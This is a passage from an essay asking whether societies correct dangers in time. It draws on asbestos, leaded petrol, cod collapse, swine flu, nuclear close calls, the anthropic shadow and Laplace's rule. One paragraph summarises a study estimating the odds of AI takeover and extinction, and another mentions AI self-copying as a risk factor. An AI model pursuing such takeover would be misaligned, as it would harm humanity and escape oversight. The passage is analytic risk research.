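The early evidence was also thin because hardly anyone was collecting it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a 2001 volume of case studies. Its concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, points out that nobody systematically monitored asbestos workers' health between 1898 and the 1920s, although the methods existed and people had recommended studies of deaths. The chapter supposes that officials expected any evidence of harm to emerge "of its own accord and in good time for corrective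 action". A planner who counts on a last-minute rescue makes the same assumption.

The editors found something similar with BSE, or mad cow disease. Britain identified the disease in 1986, but researchers did not start testing whether cows pass it to their calves until 1989. They eventually found that cows do. Meanwhile, the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of danger. In many of the volume's cases, effective action came years or decades after the problem was identified, and in some it came more than a century later.

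Leaded petrol drew strong warnings from the start. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the untimely burning of fuel that damages engines. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill, some with hallucinations, after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the greater danger was that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, and that nobody would notice until nearly every car used the fuel.

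An official committee then studied the question for about seven months. It examined some 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of poisoning and saw no good grounds for a ban. It also said that wider use might produce different results and asked for further government research, but the government did not follow up. For roughly the next forty years, an industry-funded laboratory did most of the research.

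The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce smog. It banned the fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Surgeon General's conference.

Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022), in *PNAS*, estimated that about 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had harmful levels of lead in their blood as small children, and that the population had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of between two and three points per person. The IQ estimate depends on how steeply IQ falls as blood lead rises, which researchers can measure only roughly. Engineers already knew in the 1920s that ethanol, like lead, prevented engine knock, so people didn't have to wait for an alternative to be invented.

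The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed much faster. Trawlers, most of them foreign, took more than 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada claimed control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and expected the stock to recover. Government scientists estimated the stock's size partly from how much fish the trawlers caught per hour. This catch rate stayed high while the cod declined, because crews were getting better at finding fish and cod gather in dense shoals even when few are left.

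Small-boat fishermen along Canada's coast noticed that they were catching fewer and smaller cod. In 1986 biologists working for them argued that the official estimates of the cod stock were too high, and by early 1989 the government's own scientists agreed. Their advice would have cut the 1989 quota to about 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister set it at 235,000. By the time Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, the spawning stock had fallen to about 1 per cent of its former size. Around 30,000 people lost their work. Canada reopened the commercial fishery only in June 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

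The closure came six years after the biologists' report, which was too late for the cod. The delay was shorter than those for asbestos and lead, but the time available to act was shorter still, so ranking cases by the length of the delay would be misleading.

These cases show that late corrections happen and the harm that can result, but not how often they happen. The first *Late lessons* volume covers cases chosen because people had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none that they thought suitable.

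### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second *Late lessons* volume in 2013. They looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that did not exist, searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", following up references and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, mostly in a few books and lists by critics of regulation.

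They then counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. An authority had to have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later science also had to show, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from a scale used for climate science, on which it means 67 to 95 per cent confidence. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for reviews by national bodies, and used individual studies only if neither existed.

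| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard existed and people or wildlife were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | The critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
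| Trade-off | Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The case meets both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

About a third of the supposed false alarms were real risks, and slightly more than a third were unresolved. One of the 28 real risks was the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed.

In two of the four false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, regulators relied on animal studies that turned out to be a poor guide to human health. The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, but most scientists now think the mechanism behind the rats' cancer does not work the same way in people. Regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, after early studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring.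 Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

The third false positive is less convincing. In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungus, destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more in case it came back. It returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Calling this a false positive seems wrong to me if the danger existed and the weather happened to limit it.

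### The swine flu programme of 1976

The fourth case, swine flu, is a better example of a costly overreaction. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

Officials had several reasons to expect a severe epidemic. Scientists had seen new strains appear in a few people at the end of one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. One theory held that big epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977, and another held that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years, which also fitted that date. The 1957 pandemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached people, and about 70,000 Americans had died.

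At a meeting of the government's vaccine advisers in March, one member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others apparently talked about it during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Later that month, President Gerald Ford asked a group of experts for their view. They voted unanimously to go ahead, although many felt he had already decided. He then asked Congress for 135 million dollars to vaccinate the whole population.

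Some evidence against the programme was available before it began. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also suggested the disease would be mild.

The programme vaccinated about 40 million of some 200 million Americans. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million of the rest. The government stopped the vaccinations, and the pandemic never came.

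Hansen and Tickner put the direct cost at more than 100 million dollars for the federal government and 24 million for states and local agencies. People filed more than 4,100 lawsuits, and compensation and legal costs probably added about another 100 million. The programme also had some benefits, including a national disease-monitoring system and better knowledge of how to make flu vaccines.

Even with hindsight, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what officials knew and how many people might have died. That seems fair for the original order of vaccine. The decision to vaccinate people before anyone had found the virus outside Fort Dix is harder to defend, since officials could at least have openly discussed storing the vaccine and reconsidered when the British results came in.

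### How far to trust the count of four

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, meaning real dangers that people failed to prevent. Their study does not support that comparison, because they did not count false negatives. It supports the narrower claim that many of the examples critics cite of excessive regulation are poor ones.

Their first condition leaves out alarms that regulators never acted on, which makes sense in a study of regulation. But it also excludes the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism, a false alarm that led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Reclassifying all 11 unregulated alarms as false would not help much either, because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections.

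The second condition is hard to meet, and much depends on who decides whether a question is settled. In 1992 US regulators took most silicone breast implants off the market because of fears that they caused autoimmune disease. An Institute of Medicine panel found no good evidence for this in 1999, and the implants returned in 2006. Hansen and Tickner class the case as unresolved, but a critic of regulation would call it a false alarm. Doctors have since linked some implants to a rare lymphoma, which was not the danger regulators feared in 1992.

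Some of the unresolved verdicts instead understate the danger. Hansen and Tickner also class BSE and its human form, variant CJD, as unresolved, although variant CJD had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticised an earlier version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007. He praised the idea of testing how often precaution goes wrong, but argued that the researchers had labelled uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true size of the risk, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. If he is right, they would have found few false positives even if there were many.

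Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The possible range is wide:

- Their own count gives 4 false alarms out of 88, or about 5 per cent.
- If only cases with a clear verdict of real or false count, the share is 4 out of 32, or 12.5 per cent.
- If every unregulated alarm was also false, the share of the full list is 15 out of 88, or 17 per cent.
- If every unresolved case also turns out to be false, it is 47 out of 88, or 53 per cent.

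The last figure is surely too high, since BSE is among the unresolved cases. Even correct verdicts on all 88 cases would not show how common false alarms are among warnings in general, because critics had picked these cases as examples of overreaction. False alarms are therefore probably more common on this list than among all warnings. On the other hand, the list omits false alarms that nobody recognized. Once a government bans a chemical, scientists have less reason to study it, and the evidence that would clear it may never appear.

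### Two attempts at a base rate of catastrophe

Other researchers have counted disasters, which avoids the problem of judging warnings. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2022) took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, and as a "strict" catastrophe if it killed at least 1 per cent within a decade.

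He found 85 catastrophes, of which 17 met the strict definition: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have occurred since 1500, or about two per century. Covid-19 meets only the looser definition, because its excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were about 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

Steinhardt also found that, above the 1 per cent threshold, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity. Catastrophes that kill 10 per cent of humanity should therefore be ten times as rare as those that kill 1 per cent:

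0.02 × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.002 a year.

Over 25 years, that gives a chance of about 5 per cent. Steinhardt, who works on AI, expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. This second figure is his own judgement, not a result from the data. He based it on features that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe, such as the ability to copy itself and act in coordinated groups.

The record has gaps. Catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, but Steinhardt thinks this is very likely because people recorded a larger share of them. Catastrophes have been rarer since about 1950. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. He credits better food production and the dominance of the United States, and thinks only the food production is likely to last.

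He also says that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe in his strict sense. This is partly because his lists cover only wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Smoking killed around 100 million people in the twentieth century, easily enough to meet his looser definition, but it falls outside those categories. Slow industrial harms such as asbestos and lead are missing for the same reason, and late correction is most typical of them.

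In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Since there are no past cases of superhuman AGI, he used several reference classes it might belong to, including the arrival of a much more intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, earlier inventions, governments and corporations, existing AI systems, and products with dangerous defects. For each he estimated how often the result was extinction, or what share of the available resources the newcomer took over.

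Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 per cent, depending on the kind of average. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control range from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. He calls the exercise rough and treats the numbers as a starting point from which people should adjust.

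The calculation for earlier inventions shows why the range is so wide. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the number of extinctions is always zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which favours neither high nor low rates. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a risk of

1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*).

If he groups similar inventions into categories, *n* is about 10 and the risk within ten years of the invention is about 4.5 per cent. If he counts each invention separately, *n* is about 90 and the risk falls to about 0.5 per cent. Both calculations use the same history and differ only in whether he counts, say, two kinds of bomb as one invention or two.

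The rate for species also depends on the reference class. About half of all species of large land animals died out in the millennia after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the rate is 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff also divides this by the eight living species of great ape, since the other seven have not caused any extinctions that he knows of, and gets about 6 per cent. Dividing by roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent. He gives the most weight to the class of intelligent species, but admits that his weights are intuitive.

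### Choosing the denominator

Neither of these base rates measures how often people correct a danger in time. Steinhardt divides the number of catastrophes by the number of years, so a century in which people averted ten disasters counts the same as one in which nothing threatened them. He also wonders whether years are the right unit, since the world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If risk grows with each doubling, catastrophes should now be coming much faster, but he did not see this in his data.

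For the argument about rescue, the denominator has to be some set of dangers or warnings, and the choice of set matters a great deal. A dozen well-known alarms can illustrate this: Crookes's wheat shortage, Ehrlich's famines, the ozone layer, Y2K, a new coronavirus after SARS, asbestos, leaded petrol, northern cod, swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and the 1971 corn blight.

| Which alarms count | Alarms | No severe harm followed |
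|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12 | 8 (67 per cent) |
| Only those with good evidence that the danger was real | 7 | 3 (43 per cent) |
| Only real dangers that could have caused a global catastrophe | 2 | 1 (50 per cent) |

The first row looks more reassuring than it is because five of its eight good outcomes come from alarms that were wrong, at least about the date or the scale, as Crookes's and Ehrlich's were. The other three are ozone, Y2K and corn blight, and the good outcome for corn blight was due to the weather. People themselves corrected two of the seven real dangers before severe harm. Only ozone and the coronavirus remain in the bottom row, which is too few cases to support any rate.

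Another author could reasonably classify several of these cases differently. Leaded petrol reached almost every country, so it might belong in the bottom row, and somebody who counts extra skin cancers as severe harm would mark ozone as a late correction. The dozen are also famous cases rather than a sample, so the percentages have no value as estimates. They only show how one person can look at this history and say that most alarms come to nothing, while another says that people usually correct real dangers late. Both can be right, because the first claim is about all alarms and the second is only about the real dangers.

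Which past warnings a planner should count depends on what the planner already knows. If nobody has examined a new warning yet, all past warnings of that kind are a sensible place to start. Once there is good evidence that the danger is real, the false alarms should be left out, because counting them makes a rescue look more likely than it is. In counting expert-backed warnings, Will Petillo tried to apply this kind of filter before looking at the outcomes.

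Answering this question properly would require a complete census of warnings and their outcomes, and none seems to exist. To make one, researchers would have to choose an archive in advance, such as a century of factory inspectors' reports, and follow up every warning in it, including the forgotten ones. In 1898, for example, British inspectors named asbestos and three other dusts as especially dangerous, so researchers would have to trace all four.

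## How much can a record of survival tell us about the next danger?

Suppose researchers did make such a census and found ten real dangers of the same kind, each followed by a rescue in time. That record would justify less confidence about the eleventh danger than most people would feel, mainly because ten is a small number.

### Ten rescues out of ten

The usual method for a record this short is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every danger has the same unknown chance of rescue, *p*, and it starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the chance is *p*, ten rescues in a row happen with probability *p*¹⁰. After ten rescues, a value of 0.9 therefore deserves about 350 times as much weight as a value of 0.5. Averaging *p* with these new weights gives the chance that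 the eleventh danger will end in a rescue too:

∫*p*¹¹ d*p* ÷ ∫*p*¹⁰ d*p* = 1/12 ÷ 1/11 = 11/12,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance of failure is the remaining 1/12, or about 8 per cent. A quicker way to get the same answer is to add one imaginary rescue and one imaginary failure to the record, which makes one failure in twelve.

A cautious planner may care more about how high the failure rate could be. If it is *r*, ten rescues in a row happen with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

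*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

After ten straight rescues, statisticians would put a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, ten straight rescues would happen less than one time in twenty. A rate of 20 per cent would produce them about one time in nine, which is too often to rule it out.

Planners also rarely face just one more danger. The chance that the next five all end in rescue is

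11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15 × 15/16 = 11/16.

Each fraction comes from applying Laplace's rule again, with one more rescue added to the record. The chance of at least one failure is the remaining 5/16, or about 31 per cent. In general, after *n* rescues, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* dangers is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

| Rescues so far, with no failures | Chance that the next one fails | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next five |
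|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 per cent | 45 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 8 per cent | 26 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent | 6 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100 | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |

By January 1986 NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew, so Laplace's rule gave the next flight a 1 in 26 chance of disaster. That flight, *Challenger*, broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Laplace's rule overestimated the risk, but 24 safe flights were too few to justify the managers' figure.

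The result also depends on the calculation's starting assumption. Freitas-Groff's estimate for earlier inventions used a different one, the Jeffreys prior, which gives a risk of 1 in 22 for the same ten rescues. With a hundred cases, the two risks would still differ by a factor of two, though both would be small.

More important, Laplace's rule assumes that all the dangers are alike and that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. Shuttle flights roughly fit this description, but historical rescues don't. The Green Revolution, for example, depended on the Haber-Bosch process, so they are not two separate successes. And if five of the ten dangers resembled Y2K, with a known deadline and a known repair, they are weak evidence about a danger that has neither. Leaving them out raises the estimated risk for the next danger from 8 to 14 per cent and the upper bound from 26 to 45 per cent. No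 formula can correct for a new danger that is harder than all ten.

### Dangers that would leave nobody to count them

Anyone who relies on a count of rescues also assumes that people would have noticed the failures. People did notice the harm from asbestos and the collapse of cod stocks. But if some past danger had killed everybody, nobody would be here to record it, so any list we have contains only dangers that somebody survived.

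Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of extreme catastrophes. Their example is a gigantic volcanic eruption. If 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption during some period, and intelligent life survives only one eruption in ten, then life survives on 50 of the 500 planets that have an eruption and on all 500 without one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, then have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

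The deadlier a type of catastrophe is, the more a record of survival understates the risk. If nobody ever survives it, the inhabitants of any planet will find none in their past, however dangerous their surroundings. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

Imagine that humanity has come through five crises, each of which would have killed everyone if it had gone wrong. If rescue succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the probability of surviving all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The five survivals therefore favour the higher rate by about 25 to 1. But suppose we may take it as given that observers exist, since nobody could have observed anything else. Then five survivals are certain at either rate, the ratio falls to 1 to 1,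 and nobody can learn anything about the rate from the survivals.

Several critics argue that people should not assume this. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would be safe whatever happened on Earth. Jill sees that life on Earth has lasted a very long time, and nobody would object if she took this as evidence that fatal eruptions there are rare. Jack knows as much about Earth's history as Jill does. He could not have lived to see life on Earth wiped out, but Thomas argues that this is irrelevant, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had.

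He also explains that the factor of 5.5 describes what someone who already knows the true chance should expect survivors to find. If that chance is one in two, survivors should find an eruption in only one period out of eleven. Survivors who find one in eleven shouldn't conclude that the true chance is one in two, because their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. This evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the proposed correction raises it, so survivors with a long record should believe the rate they observe.

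In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and must play again with either gun. Anyone who thinks they learned nothing from surviving should be indifferent between the guns. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. One commenter on the essay defended ignoring one's own survival but later withdrew the argument.

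Crisford did find one way to make the shadow appear. It requires a very large number of inhabited planets, and people have to think of themselves as a random pick from only the observers at the same stage of their planet's history. He found no good reason to choose that group over, say, all observers who ever live, and it isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean outside a simplified example.

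The critics seem to be right, so the ratio of 25 to 1 holds. But even a 95 per cent rescue rate means a 23 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next five crises. The small sample is a bigger problem here than the missing observers, because the same five survivals favour a rate of 99 per cent over 95 per cent by only 1.2 to 1. They hardly help with the question a planner would most like to settle, which is how close the rate is to 100 per cent.

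Even if the critics are wrong, the anthropic shadow applies to few of the dangers in this debate. Ćirković and colleagues limit it to hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, whose frequency is uncertain, and for which the evidence comes mainly from Earth's own past. They have asteroids and volcanoes in mind, and they note that we can seldom learn much from deep history about dangers that people create. Famine, Y2K, leaded petrol, the thinning ozone layer and Covid-19 would have left many survivors however badly they went, and most nuclear wars probably would too. If people survived nine in ten nuclear wars, the formula that gave the factor of 5.5 would give about 1.06.

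The purest test case comes from physics, where some people feared that a particle accelerator might trigger "vacuum decay", a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays with far more energy had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without harm. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, did not accept survival alone as evidence, so they looked at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before a disaster could strike. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred, at 95 per cent confidence, that these disasters come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas calculates that treating survival as ordinary evidence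 would have given 4.5 billion years, so the dispute about principle changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

### Thirteen nuclear close calls

Luck is a bigger problem than missing observers in learning from the nuclear record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each year were an independent trial, those 81 years without nuclear use would put the upper bound on the risk at about 3.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use in the next century would be more than 97 per cent. The record is also consistent with a risk so low that it would hardly matter. Narrowing that range requires looking at what happened during those years.

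*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study from the London research institute Chatham House, examined 13 cases since 1962 in which somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. It found that individuals had prevented a launch several times, often by disobeying orders or procedures, and concluded that the risk was higher than people had thought.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines into the Atlantic, each with a nuclear torpedo. According to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), their crews could launch without asking Moscow. American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small depth charges to signal it to surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow and could not tell the signal from an attack. According to the science magazine Nautilus, two of the three senior officers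 wanted to fire the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov was the flotilla's chief of staff and happened to be travelling on B-59. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state who advised President Kennedy during the crisis, later attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck".

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the new system, so he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, and that some of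 his colleagues, whose training was more military, might have reported it as a real attack.

Other people see the same events as evidence that safeguards worked. In a 2017 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known close calls and argued that none had brought the world to the edge of nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed the alarm on, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and the ground radars would have shown no missiles. The Soviet armed forces put an officer between the satellites and the general staff so that somebody could use judgement. In 1979, when a training scenario on an American computer looked like a massive Soviet attack, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and within minutes found no sign of one. Even the story of B-59 is uncertain, because it relies heavily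 on what one officer on board said decades later, and veterans from the other submarines have doubted it.

This is a fair correction to the more dramatic accounts, and Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that experts dispute which cases were really close calls. But safeguards can also create danger. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes a night during the Cuban crisis when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

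It's also hard to credit a procedure with a good outcome that someone reached by departing from it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that people have become overconfident in their ability to control a nuclear crisis, and that this overconfidence is itself dangerous. He studied how France remembers the Cuban crisis because it shows some of the causes of overconfidence in an acute form. He was also one of the four researchers who produced the Chatham House list, so the two works are not independent, but his point doesn't depend on the list. If leaders believe that skill saved them when luck did, they will expect to manage the next crisis too, and may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

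The two camps mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how likely each event was to end in a launch. Thirteen cases in the 52 years from 1962 to 2014 average one every four years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the risk is about 0.25 per cent a year, or 12 per cent over fifty years. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it is about 2.5 per cent a year, or 72 per cent over fifty years. Counting outcomes cannot settle which figure is closer to the truth, because thirteen survivals would be quite likely at 1 per cent and would still happen about a quarter of the time at 10 per cent. Historians can narrow the range only by working out how many further checks stood between the mistake and a launch in each case, and whether those checks would have failed together.

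### What people learn from a near miss

People often become less careful after a near miss. In principle they should become more careful, because they have learned how a disaster could happen without having to suffer one. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this with two experiments about space missions.

In one study, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated because time was short. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the outcomes differed. In one version, the spacecraft worked. In another, a near miss, the flaw caused a problem and the mission survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and NASA lost the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager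 about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In the other experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive when a dust storm was likely. All of them learned that a severe storm carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophic wheel failure. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In that group 75 per cent chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Those who had read about the earlier storms accepted the 40 per cent figure but felt less worried by it.

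Becoming a little less worried after a safe crossing can be reasonable. Laplace's rule also lowers the estimated risk after each success, and managers outside a laboratory don't have an exact failure rate to rely on. But a rover with a 40 per cent risk per storm would survive two storms 36 per cent of the time, so two safe crossings are only weak evidence that the risk is lower and can't justify a jump from 13 to 75 per cent.

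NASA's history suggests that the effect also occurs outside games. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and because the shuttles returned safely, managers gradually came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece hit the wing of *Columbia*. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

How people react to a near miss depends on what they notice about it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, excluding last-minute heroics. They asked people to make decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants who learned that earlier storms had done no damage took fewer precautions than those who knew nothing about earlier storms. This complacency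 went away when the description drew attention to how close the damage had come, for instance by mentioning a tree that had fallen on a neighbour's car, even though the household had been equally lucky in both descriptions.

These experiments used imaginary hazards, and most participants had nothing to lose, so the results can't show how a president or a general would react. But they give us reason to doubt that leaders who live through a close call will automatically become more careful. Someone who hears that Petrov kept calm may take away a different lesson than someone who hears how easily another officer could have been on duty.

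### Bostrom's urn

Nuclear weapons are one invention among thousands, and the longest record an optimist can appeal to is that of all inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

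Bostrom's main example of a black ball is an alternative history of nuclear physics. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that in practice only governments can do it. Physicists didn't know this when they began to think about chain reactions in the 1930s. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people in every large population want to kill as many others as they can, so cities might have become impossible to protect. It was luck that bombs turned out to be hard to make, just as it was luck that chlorine was chosen over bromine, since nobody made that choice to protect the ozone layer.

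Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve their common problems, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. He doesn't claim to have proved that a black ball exists.

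A long run of harmless inventions is evidence against a high proportion of black balls. The fact that only survivors can examine the record does not weaken this evidence much. By "devastation" Bostrom means something like the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which would leave most people alive to record it, so historians would know if one invention in ten had been that dangerous.

The run is much weaker evidence that the urn contains no black balls. According to Laplace's rule, after 100 harmless draws the chance of a black ball on the next draw is about 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one in the next 100 is about 50 per cent. Counting the same history as 1,000 smaller inventions leaves the second figure at about 50 per cent, provided the future is divided in the same way. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 29 per cent. Neither figure is a very reliable forecast, but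 they show that after a clean record, the risk from the next invention can be small while the risk over the next few generations remains large.

The comparison with an urn also has weak points. Balls in an urn don't affect one another, whereas a vaccine can make a disease less dangerous, so some white balls may turn a later black one grey. People can also examine an invention before building it, and can decide not to build it. The harm a technology does depends partly on the society that has it, so one that would ruin a world with weak policing might do little harm in a world with strong controls. These differences could make the future safer than the past draws suggest. But inventors don't draw at random. They tend to work on what has recently become possible, and the most powerful weapons and pathogens that people can make today were beyond the reach of any inventor in 1800, so two centuries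 of looms, engines and dyes are poor evidence about them.

During the Second World War, the physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. No explosive had ever done so, but they still calculated how fast burning air would lose its heat and concluded, correctly, that the fire could not sustain itself. Such calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to produce an explosion of about 6 megatons, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react. It did react, and the explosion reached 15 megatons and spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

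## What had to be in place for a correction to arrive in time?

A correction comes in time only if people finish responding before the lead time runs out:

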